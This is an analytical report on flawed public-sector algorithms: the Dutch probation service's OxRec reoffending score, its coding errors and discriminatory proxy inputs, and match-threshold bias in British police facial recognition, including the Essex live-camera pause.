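The letter also announced a pilot in which enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is a good way to test their judgment, because if they find problems as often among randomly chosen people as among those they suspect, their suspicions are of little use. The random checks can also show which groups staff suspect too often.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem, because an applicant cannot easily tell whether a caseworker would have let a similar application from someone else pass. The city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but did not sort them by type. Since 2020, only four complaints had the word "discrimination" in the recorded subject. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, according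 to the Pulitzer Center story.

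## The Dutch probation service's reoffending score

The Dutch probation service began using a reoffending score called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) nationwide in 2018. The software miscalculated people's risk from the start, but nobody noticed until government inspectors examined the code in 2025.

Three organizations do probation work in the Netherlands: Reclassering Nederland, an umbrella body for addiction services, and a branch of the Salvation Army. Prosecutors, judges and the prison service ask them for advice about suspects, convicted people and prisoners. A probation worker interviews the person, consults judicial records, estimates the risk of a new offense and recommends conditions that could lower it, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. OxRec is a compulsory part of that work. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates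 chance of reoffending* (2026) reports about 44,000 uses a year.

### From 13 answers to a percentage

The worker answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person's sex, age, length of detention, current and past convictions for violence, marital status, education, work, income, neighborhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. In the calculation for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report published by the Inspectorate of Justice and Security on February 12, 2026, gives the fullest account of the score.

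OxRec is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting how long it takes until something happens. In outline, such a model turns the total, z, into a probability like this:

risk = 1 − S^(e^z)

Among people with a total of zero, S is the share who would not reoffend within the period. Suppose a man who does not misuse drugs has an 8% risk of violent reoffending within two years. If he did misuse drugs and nothing else changed, his risk would be about 12%. A woman with his original answers would have a risk of about 2%.

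The tool gives the percentage chance of any new offense and of a violent one, within one year and within two. The two-year figures determine the risk category.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offense | Under 30% | 30–49% | 50% or more |
| Violent offense | Under 10% | 10–29% | 30% or more |

The answer about drugs would therefore move the man in the example from low to medium.

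Researchers at Oxford University calculated the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Before the launch, the probation service asked them to test the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The predictions were much too high, so the developers lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way but kept the Swedish weights. The tool was also worse at ranking Dutch people by risk. Given a person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score 75% of the time in Sweden and 68% of the time in the Netherlands, compared with 50% for guessing.

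### How the score reached the courtroom

The software copied the percentages and categories into the worker's report. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, they appear in an appendix that goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the total is probably higher.

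Officially, workers could use the score as a "mirror" to check their own judgment, and they could depart from it if they gave reasons. Their final judgment matched the score in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. A good tool and a good worker would often agree anyway, so this does not prove that workers deferred to the score. The inspectorate was also concerned that the software showed the score and then immediately asked for the worker's final judgment. Another concern was a training podcast that told staff their own judgment was as reliable as flipping a coin. The podcast also suggested that a worker who judged the risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below medium.

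The inspectors interviewed five probation workers. Workers told them that the score counted as much as their own estimate and could decide a doubtful case. Some added that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could disagree with the tool. An earlier study by the university VU Amsterdam had found that the score and the person's criminal record influenced workers' final judgments the most. For violent reoffending, the score had the most influence.

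### Three faults in the code

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The probation service's programmers had swapped them, so the software overestimated the risk of reoffending for people outside prison and underestimated it for prisoners.

The programmers had also set the software to treat anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. The swap happened to cancel this error, because the software applied the formula labeled for non-prisoners to these short-term prisoners, and that formula was actually the one for prisoners.

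The third fault was that the software used the wrong weight for drug misuse when scoring general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. In a Cox model, this would lower a correct risk of 50% to about 48%, which is enough to move a drug user from high to medium risk.

The service corrected the swap in the fall of 2025, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to parliament. Correcting only the swap would have created a new error, because the six-month rule would then have assigned short-term prisoners the wrong formula. The letter mentions "some adjustments" but does not say whether the service changed that rule too.

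The inspectors also objected to how the service had left out two of the Swedish model's inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. It scores everyone as having no severe mental illness, and a worker who knows that a client is psychotic cannot enter it. Leaving out an input properly requires recalculating all the other weights, which the service never had anyone do.

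The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 remaining inputs also differ from those used to build the model. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands volunteering and looking after one's children also count.

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, told NL Times that the software errors arose in the local system and that the original developers had no part in them. He also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying his team had adapted it for the Dutch population. The adaptation adjusted the overall level of risk, but the weights, which determine how people rank against each other, still come from the Swedish data.

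### What the 21% means

The inspectors estimated the effect using every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, rather than real cases. They calculated the score for each combination twice, once with the developers' published formulas and once with the service's version, which had the swapped formulas, the wrong weight and the two missing inputs.

| Result of the service's version | Any new offense | Violent offense |
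|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of combinations were put in the wrong category, usually one that was too low. The calculated percentage was never exactly right, but the error was often too small to change the category.

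Struijs, a member of parliament for the party 50PLUS, cited the inspectorate's press release for a larger figure, that the risk was estimated too high or too low in about a quarter of cases. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) contains the question and the government's answer. The quarter may simply be 21% rounded up. It could also refer to combinations with at least one wrong category, for general or violent reoffending, which must make up between 21% and 27% of the total. The 21% figure is better to use because it is more precise, but neither figure shows that a fifth or a quarter of the *advice* was wrong, because the inspectors did not study what workers recommended.

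The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of real people, so multiplying it by 44,000 does not show that the tool misclassified 9,000 people a year. The simulation gives a very rare combination the same weight as a common one. Counting every combination once would mean that half of the simulated people had a severe mental illness, whereas Fazel says that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have one. The simulation's ratio of prisoners to non-prisoners also comes from the options on the form, not from the service's caseload. If a larger share of the people the service assesses are outside prison, it overestimated risk more often than in the simulation.

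Fazel thinks the inspectorate overstated the effect. He simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. A simulated population can be closer to reality than a list of combinations, but an average can hide errors in individual cases. In the inspectors' results for general reoffending, the predicted risk was too low in 75% of combinations and too high in the rest, and the typical error was about five points. The average falls to about two points if errors in opposite directions cancel, but that doesn't help a suspect whose risk the tool overestimates.

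### Neighborhood and income

Before the launch, the service dropped the question about migration background because using it would have broken the constitutional ban on discrimination. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighborhood score could have a similar effect. Some Dutch neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a person's address can indicate their ethnicity.

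The service answered that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the neighborhood score selected people by socioeconomic status, not by race or origin. The inspectorate notes that neither explained why the score could not stand in for ethnicity, as van Dijck had argued it could.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since published standards for risk profiling, which list both neighborhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, which include showing that they substantially improve the predictions, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had not compared OxRec with a version that omitted the two inputs. In 2020 it had argued that the neighborhood score hardly mattered, because it changed the predicted risk by only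 0 to 2% on average. If so, there was little reason to keep it, and even a small change can move someone into a different risk category. The inspectors concluded that the current use of OxRec was unlawful because of these inputs.

In DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, defended the earlier decision. She said the service had taken the warning very seriously, but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time that neighborhood and income were relevant. That evidence shows that the inputs are related to reoffending, but not whether the tool needs them or whom they disadvantage. The service measured neither in the five years after van Dijck's article.

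The government has not accepted that the two inputs must be removed. State secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and agreed that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. This describes the trade-off fairly, but someone still has to calculate how much accuracy the inputs add.

### The checks that were missing

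European privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment for this kind of profiling. The service had made one for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. The service had none for OxRec or for the three other tools it uses to predict reoffending by male sex offenders.

The service also never checked OxRec's predictions against what happened after 2018. Doing so would probably have exposed the swap. Suppose the tool predicts that 35% of a group will reoffend and 40% do, a gap close to the average error in the simulation. Detecting that gap reliably requires outcomes for about 750 people, and the service was using the tool more than 800 times a week. OxRec also predicts reoffending within one year, so the first outcomes could have arrived in 2019. A programmer could have caught the fault even before the launch with a simpler test, by calculating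 the risk of a few imaginary people by hand from the published formulas and comparing the results with the software's.

Nobody was responsible for arranging such tests. Knowledge about algorithms was scattered across the three organizations, and their boards made decisions as questions came up. The concerns about discrimination in the 2020 warning were one reason the inspectorate later chose to investigate the probation service, and its inspectors then found the programming errors.

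### Repair it quickly or switch it off

The inspectorate's central advice is a stop condition. It said it would be logical for the service to repair all the faults in the software as soon as possible and, if it could not do so in the short term, to halt OxRec, perhaps temporarily. The inspectorate added that it had not studied how a halt would affect the service's work, and that the service expected very serious operational consequences.

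The inspectorate set this condition after seven years of use, too late to prevent the harm. The threshold is clear, since a single unrepaired software fault is enough to trigger it. But the inspectorate did not say how many weeks "short term" meant, named no fallback, and left the decision to the organizations that had made the errors. The condition also covers only software faults, so if the service had corrected the code within a month, it could have kept using inputs that the inspectorate considered unlawful.

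The inspectorate's caution was defensible, because halting a tool used in every probation report in the country could delay court cases or make the advice worse. The inspectorate had no evidence about either risk, but it could have asked the probation service to produce some by a set date. Instead, the only source on the damage that halting the tool would do was the service itself, which wanted to keep it.

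The service's description of OxRec as only a mirror that workers consulted at the end is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the tool's absence would be very damaging. If the claim is right, workers must have relied on OxRec more than the description suggests. The best answer is that the difficulty was practical, because the tool was a compulsory step in the software and thousands of reports a month had to follow a new procedure.

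### Seven months to a pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The inspectorate tells the boards of the three organizations about its first findings and the risks of OxRec |
| Fall 2025 | The service corrects the swapped formulas |
| December 2025 | The inspectorate delivers its final report |
| February 12, 2026 | The inspectorate publishes the report, and the service pauses OxRec |

At the usual rate, workers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times between the first warning and the pause, although the worst fault was gone for part of that time. Struijs asked why the service had not stopped using it sooner. Van Bruggen answered that a pause sounds like a small change but affects many workers, that the service needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of its advice, and that an earlier pause had not been considered possible.

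Some preparation was necessary, but the answer does not explain a delay of seven months, because the new procedure is mostly the old one without its last step. The service could have told judges and prosecutors in July that the scores were unreliable, without changing how workers wrote their reports. Neither the letter nor the answers to parliament mention such a warning. The inspectorate had set no deadline, and the pause began on the day the public learned of the faults, which suggests that publication prompted it.

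During the pause, workers still estimate the risk of reoffending. They use structured professional judgment, which means they go through a fixed list of nine topics before reaching a conclusion: criminal record, housing, daily activities, finances, relationships, social network, substance use, mental and social functioning, and attitude. In place of the score, a second person reads the assessment or colleagues discuss it. The service agreed on this arrangement with the prosecutors, the courts and the prison service.

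The fallback is usable, and workers already knew most of it. Whether it is better than OxRec is unknown. The service had justified OxRec by citing research that found workers do better with a score than without one. A second reader may also share the first reader's prejudices. The list includes finances and housing, so a person's income and address can still influence the advice, though less visibly.

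The pause does not cover the three tools for sex offenders. The inspectors found no faults in their code, and the ministry saw no need to stop them. But those tools also lacked data protection assessments, the service had never tested any of them on its own clients, and two had no known Dutch validation.

The ministry's letter requires the service to verify all of the software before it resumes using OxRec. The service intends to bring the tool back once it has made all the improvements, which include a protocol for regular evaluation and an investigation of the neighborhood and income inputs. The letter sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on differences between groups. The inspectorate had recommended a progress report every six months, while the government promised parliament an update in the fall of 2026.

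By early December 2026 there was no public sign of that update or of OxRec's return. The Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in development", with a new validation under way. That entry was last changed four days after the pause. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's requirements for older public systems like it apply only from August 2030.

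### Too low for some, too high for others

OxRec's faults produced scores that were too low as well as too high, though most discussions of risk assessment tools concentrate on the high ones. The swap gave scores that were too low to prisoners, including those the authorities might release early, and scores that were too high to people outside prison, including suspects whom no court had convicted. People with psychosis also got scores that were too low, and some of them may have missed treatment that a judge would otherwise have ordered.

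In parliamentary questions, Struijs asked how many violent offenders had gone free early because of the tool. Another set of questions concerned whether anyone had demonstrably received a harsher punishment, and Van Bruggen said that no such case was known. Westerik told the television program *Nieuwsuur* that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely.

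These answers provide little reassurance, because a defendant could not have known that the formulas were the wrong way round, just as a resident could not have traced a patrol to the Crime Anticipation System. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's internal memo *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

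Even a perfect repair would not reduce both kinds of harm. Suppose 100 people have a true risk of 50%, but the faulty software scores them at 45% and calls them medium risk. The corrected software rightly calls them all high risk, which alerts judges to the 50 who will reoffend. But the 50 who will not reoffend may now face stricter conditions or longer in custody. A stop condition for such a tool therefore needs separate limits for scores that underestimate risk and scores that overestimate it, and someone has to decide how many unnecessary restrictions are acceptable for each offense prevented. The service took its risk categories from the developers, and those categories already imply an answer.

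The government says that nobody can establish how the faults affected past advice, because the advice always rested on human judgment that can't be reconstructed. This is true of any single report, but the inspectorate points out that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain the model. With the same data, it could recalculate the scores of real clients, count how many had been put in the wrong category, and find out which of them are still in custody or under supervision. It could also compare workers' judgments before and after it corrected the swap in the fall of 2025. If the workers began rating prisoners as more dangerous and other people as less so, the faulty scores had probably been influencing their advice.

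## Facial recognition in British policing

The Dutch probation service could either repair OxRec or switch it off. Police who use facial recognition can also raise the match threshold, which immediately reduces false matches. British police chiefs raised it nationally in 2024, after a test found that the software made more mistakes about some groups than others, but reversed the decision the following month. In 2025, Essex Police stopped using its cameras for more than six months, then restarted them with the same match threshold.

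### What the match threshold does

Facial recognition software reports a possible match when the similarity score for two faces is above a set threshold. Two pictures of the same person usually score high, but bad light or an awkward angle can lower the score, and two strangers who look alike can also score high. Because the scores overlap, no threshold removes every error. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more real ones.

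The next table shows the trade-off for the software that searches Britain's Police National Database (PND). It comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The middle column covers searches for people whose photographs were in the database, and the last column covers searches for people whose photographs were not.

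| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine in ten of the false matches and loses fewer than two in 100 of the true ones. Raising it again to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches but loses another five or six true matches in 100. These numbers apply only to this software, because other products score faces differently. The Essex system, for example, uses a scale that goes up to 100.

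Police use retrospective facial recognition after a crime to search stored photographs for a match to a picture of someone they cannot name. Live facial recognition uses cameras, often on a marked van, to compare the faces of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of people the police are looking for.

When police search stored photographs, the software can wrongly match someone in the database, who may live far from the crime and never learn of the match. With live cameras, the person wrongly matched is a passer-by, whom officers may stop within minutes. Live errors are easier to count because the person can usually show who they are.

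### A biased search of 19 million photographs

The Police National Database (PND) combines records from every police force in the UK. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches a month on some 19 million custody photographs. The images they search with come from sources such as security cameras, doorbells and social media. A trained operator checks the possible matches, and an investigator then reviews any the operator confirms and looks for other evidence.

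The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, in a set of about 180,000 London custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white people. To measure the false positive rate, it ran 3,914 searches in which the set contained no photograph of the person and counted how many still returned a match.

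| Person in the picture | False positive rate at 0.80 | At 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Men | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the gaps by ethnicity, sex and age were all statistically significant. Black women had by far the highest rate, while Black men had a lower rate than Asian men or women. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

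To see whom the errors would affect in practice, the laboratory adjusted its results to match the ethnicity and sex of people whom police arrest. At a setting of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the results but about 1% of arrests. Asian men made up 27% of those wrongly placed there and 7% of arrests, while White men made up 29% of those wrongly placed there and 69% of arrests.

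Raising the match threshold reduces false matches for every group but can make the groups look more unequal. At 0.85, the false match rate for Black women is about an eighth of what it is at 0.80, but the rate for white women is zero, so the ratio between them is infinite. This change is an improvement, and would count as one under a cap on the rate for the worst-affected group, but it would count as a failure under a harm threshold written as a ratio.

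### One month at a higher setting

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the next month.

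At 25,000 searches a month, the higher setting would have reduced the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. NPCC documents described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness," and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit.

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because the higher setting probably hid many correct matches. In the laboratory, even at a setting of 0.90, the system found 92% of the people who were in the database, so a fall of three-quarters suggests that real searches work very differently. The laboratory used clear pictures and noted that police might need to adjust the threshold for the quality of their images. A blurred picture from a shop camera may score low even against the right person's photograph.

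But the higher setting also hid wrong matches, and the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the hidden matches were right or wrong. The PND holds about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory's database, so a search has many more chances to find a stranger who resembles the person in the picture. False matches were therefore probably more common in real searches than in the test at the same setting. The police could have taken a few hundred searches that returned someone only at the lower setting and checked how many led to the right person. They could then have compared the value of the lost leads with the harm of the false ones, and looked for a setting between the lower and higher ones.

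The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting police were using in December 2025, but the Home Office wrote that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at settings of about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns somebody else.

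### The case for relying on human checks

The Home Office defends the practice by saying that people review every result before the police act on it. It said that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances," and that police had reissued their training and guidance. In *Police*, a written answer to parliament, policing minister Sarah Jones (2025) said that the government had already acted on the findings.

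Human review prevents some harm. If a search returns a stranger who was in prison on the day of the crime, an investigator should notice. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Reviewers also have a hard task, because the software gives them the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. Police had the same checks before September 2024, and the NPCC still judged that the match threshold had to rise.

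According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025. Nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four officials who oversee local police forces wrote that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design." They complained that the police had known about the failures for some time without telling the communities affected.

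The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, also did not know about the bias until about a week before the Home Office published the test on December 4, 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. More than a year had passed since the NPCC lowered the threshold again, and police would have run about 350,000 searches in that time.

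In February 2026, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian reported that police had wrongly arrested a man over a burglary about 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Wilding and Booth describe the case in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, but do not say whether the search used the PND.

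The Home Office's main remedy is a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned an operational trial for early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory also tested Idemia's software for a planned national matching service (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Better software could make the dispute over the old threshold irrelevant, but police kept using the biased version while they waited for it.

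The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the PND's face search. In March 2026 the ICO was still discussing the bias with the ministry, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In November, CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells such software, discussed inspectors' findings on 291,341 police searches, nearly a year's worth at the PND's usual rate. The post advised treating a match only as a lead and recording how officers checked it. Such records would also show how often the software was wrong.

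### Essex starts using live cameras

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether it might discriminate. The ruling gave British forces a strong reason to test the technology for bias. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software used in South Wales and London, made by the Japanese company NEC. It found no significant differences between groups at a match threshold of 0.6, but more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*.

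Essex Police chose different software, from the Israeli company Corsight, and began using it in August 2024. Before the launch, the force relied on US test results supplied by the company and on a two-day trial with its own officers. In May 2025, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment, which has to consider how a policy affects different groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticized the assessment for relying on tests of other software. Those tests cannot show that the Corsight software is fair at a threshold of 55, because they covered a different product at a threshold of 0.6.

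Essex cautiously set the threshold at 55, although its trial had produced no false matches at 45. By the time of the pause, the force had used the cameras 76 times and scanned about 2.59 million faces. The system had produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones, and officers had made 120 arrests. These figures come from the force's revised *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026).

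The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, already suggests a national limit on false alerts. In most situations, fewer than one in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist should trigger one. As a harm threshold, this is so loose that it is unlikely ever to stop a deployment. At that rate, Essex could have produced almost 2,600 false alerts instead of four.

The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024. Staff had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph. Afterward, the force replayed the day's footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The software produced four more alerts, apparently for people on the watchlist whom it had missed the first time, though staff could not be certain from the images. The higher threshold may have almost halved the number of wanted people the police could find that day.

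Three more false alerts followed in nine days in August 2025. One involved a tiny, low-quality image that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The last scored 75.46, for a side-on photograph of a missing child, so a threshold of 60 or 75 would not have prevented it. Essex stopped using the cameras that day, August 26.

### The Cambridge field test

By then, the force also had reason to worry about bias. University of Cambridge researchers it had commissioned ran a test in Chelmsford in February 2025, in which 188 volunteers walked past police vans during a real deployment. At the setting of 55, the software identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black people more often than others. If 100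 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, it would identify about ten more of the Black people.

These matches are correct, so the harm is less obvious than with false ones. A wanted person has no right to escape notice, but the cameras make enforcement unequal if they lead police to catch Black people more often than others who have committed the same offense. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this warranted further investigation.

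The test also produced a few false matches. Four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black, although only about a quarter of the participants were. If every participant was equally likely to be misidentified, the number of Black people among the six would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of four or more is

15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. The terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six. The Cambridge report called the result "unlikely to be due to chance alone," which is fair. But a finding based on six people is fragile. If just one of the four had been white, the chance of a result at least that uneven would have been 17%, and few people would have remarked on it.

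Essex Police's equality assessment reports no disparity in incorrect identifications, and the force's public explanation of both tests, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), states that neither found evidence of disproportionate false matches. A more accurate summary would be that false matches were very rare, but the few in the Cambridge test mostly involved Black people.

### The laboratory's test of the same software

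The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reported results that looked more reassuring. The laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The same 401 volunteers as in the PND test each walked past the cameras about ten times, among ordinary shoppers.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
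|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Setting | Live deployment in Chelmsford | Recorded video from London and Cardiff |
| People on the watchlist identified at 55 | 51% | 89% |
| Group identified most often | Black people; men | Black men, 94% |
| Is the ethnic gap statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| People wrongly matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at 55, of whom 2 were Black |

Some of the difference in accuracy probably comes from the conditions. In the laboratory's test, the watchlist photographs were well lit and taken on the same day as the video. The weather was sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones near the cameras. Even so, the identification rate ranged from 84% to 93% between days. Matching a wanted person on a February afternoon to an old custody photograph is harder, so the Cambridge figure may be closer to what Essex should expect.

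The two tests' results on bias are more alike than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. In both, the software recognized Black men best. In the laboratory's test, the gap between Black men and white men was eight percentage points. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and sex together and found that chance could produce differences of that size 15% of the time. Comparing only Black men and white men, using the laboratory's averages and standard errors, gives a figure well under 1%. This lower figure overstates the evidence because it compares the two most extreme groups, chosen after seeing the results, but the laboratory's test does not show that there is no gap.

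The evidence on false matches also supports this conclusion. At 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, involving one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. Three people are too few to establish a difference between groups. Together, the two tests wrongly matched nine people, six of them Black, in samples that were a little over a quarter Black. If everyone faced the same risk, the chance that six or more of the nine would be Black is about 1%. This calculation is rough because the tests differed, but it uses the evidence better than treating the second test as canceling the first.

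At a setting of 50, the laboratory found a statistically significant gap in false matches. With a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, the false positive rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white people. The rate falls roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so with 1,800 photographs, close to what Essex uses, it would be about one in 3,700 for Black women. Because that rate is well below the College of Policing's limit, the laboratory considered the software equitable at 50 with 1,800 photographs, but not with 18,000.

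### Two remedies that conflict

The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering the match threshold below 55. The software would then recognize more people in every group, and the gap in correct matches might shrink. But the laboratory's results showed that a lower threshold would also increase false matches, mainly for Black people. The police could reduce the gap in correct matches only by risking a wider gap in false matches. Risk scores involve a similar trade-off because they cannot equalize every error rate between groups.

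Essex's Data Ethics Committee, an independent advisory group, discussed the problem in November 2025. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), it advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two research teams together to explain why their results differed. The published documents do not describe a joint explanation.

The force also asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. Taylor advised against a setting above 55, because the cameras would miss dangerous people, and against one below 50 except in unusual circumstances. A setting of 51 would identify 1.7 percentage points more of the people on the watchlist but increase false alarms by 0.23 percentage points, a trade-off Taylor thought was not necessarily worthwhile.

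The 0.23 figure appears to refer to the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of about 2,000 photographs, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would produce roughly one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, or about one per deployment at the pace before the pause. It would also produce about one extra correct match every 11 deployments. On these figures, Taylor's advice seems right, and keeping the threshold at 55 was reasonable. But Essex has had far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rates would predict, so a threshold of 51 might do less harm than estimated here.

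### Why Essex paused, and how it resumed

The force has given two explanations for the pause. It told the press that it stopped because the Cambridge study had indicated a potential bias. In the equality assessment, it gave the same reason but also said that the pause followed the three false alerts in August. Both could be true, since the force may have had the Cambridge results by then.

If the false alerts prompted the pause, Essex reacted on the day of the last one, faster than any other organization described so far. If the Cambridge test prompted it, the force kept the cameras running for six months after the experiment that revealed the problem. Neither document mentions a rule requiring a pause after a certain number of false alerts or at a certain gap between groups, so the decision depended on the judgment of the people in charge.

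During the pause, Corsight changed the software to reduce the gap in correct matches. The software now compares a face on camera with the watchlist only if the face has a resolution of at least 60 pixels, up from 50, and a face in a watchlist photograph must be at least 100 pixels wide. These changes should prevent errors like the one caused by the thumbnail. It is less clear that they would prevent the others, because the assessment describes one of the August images as reasonably good and another as well above the recommended file size.

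The force then relied on the laboratory's test as a second opinion. But the equality assessment dates that test to May 2025, before the pause, so the test probably did not cover the updated software. If it did not, neither published test shows whether the update reduced the bias. The force could have checked this by running the laboratory's video through both versions of the software.

The ICO revealed the pause on March 17, 2026, in a report on its November 2025 audit. By then the cameras had been off for more than six months. Three days later, Essex Police said it was confident it could start again. Woodward reported in *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* that it would do so within weeks.

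By mid-June, Essex Police listed 16 recent live facial recognition deployments on its website. They scanned 281,344 faces and led to 145 alerts and 44 arrests. By late July, the total was 57 arrests from 22 deployments, with no false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). However, one of the 16 entries records an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. If officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, a limit on false alerts would miss that harm.

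The cameras now lead to about one arrest for every 6,400 faces counted, compared with one for every 21,600 before the pause. The software may work better, or the police may choose better locations. The change may also come from the new image settings, if the system no longer counts people who appear too small on camera.

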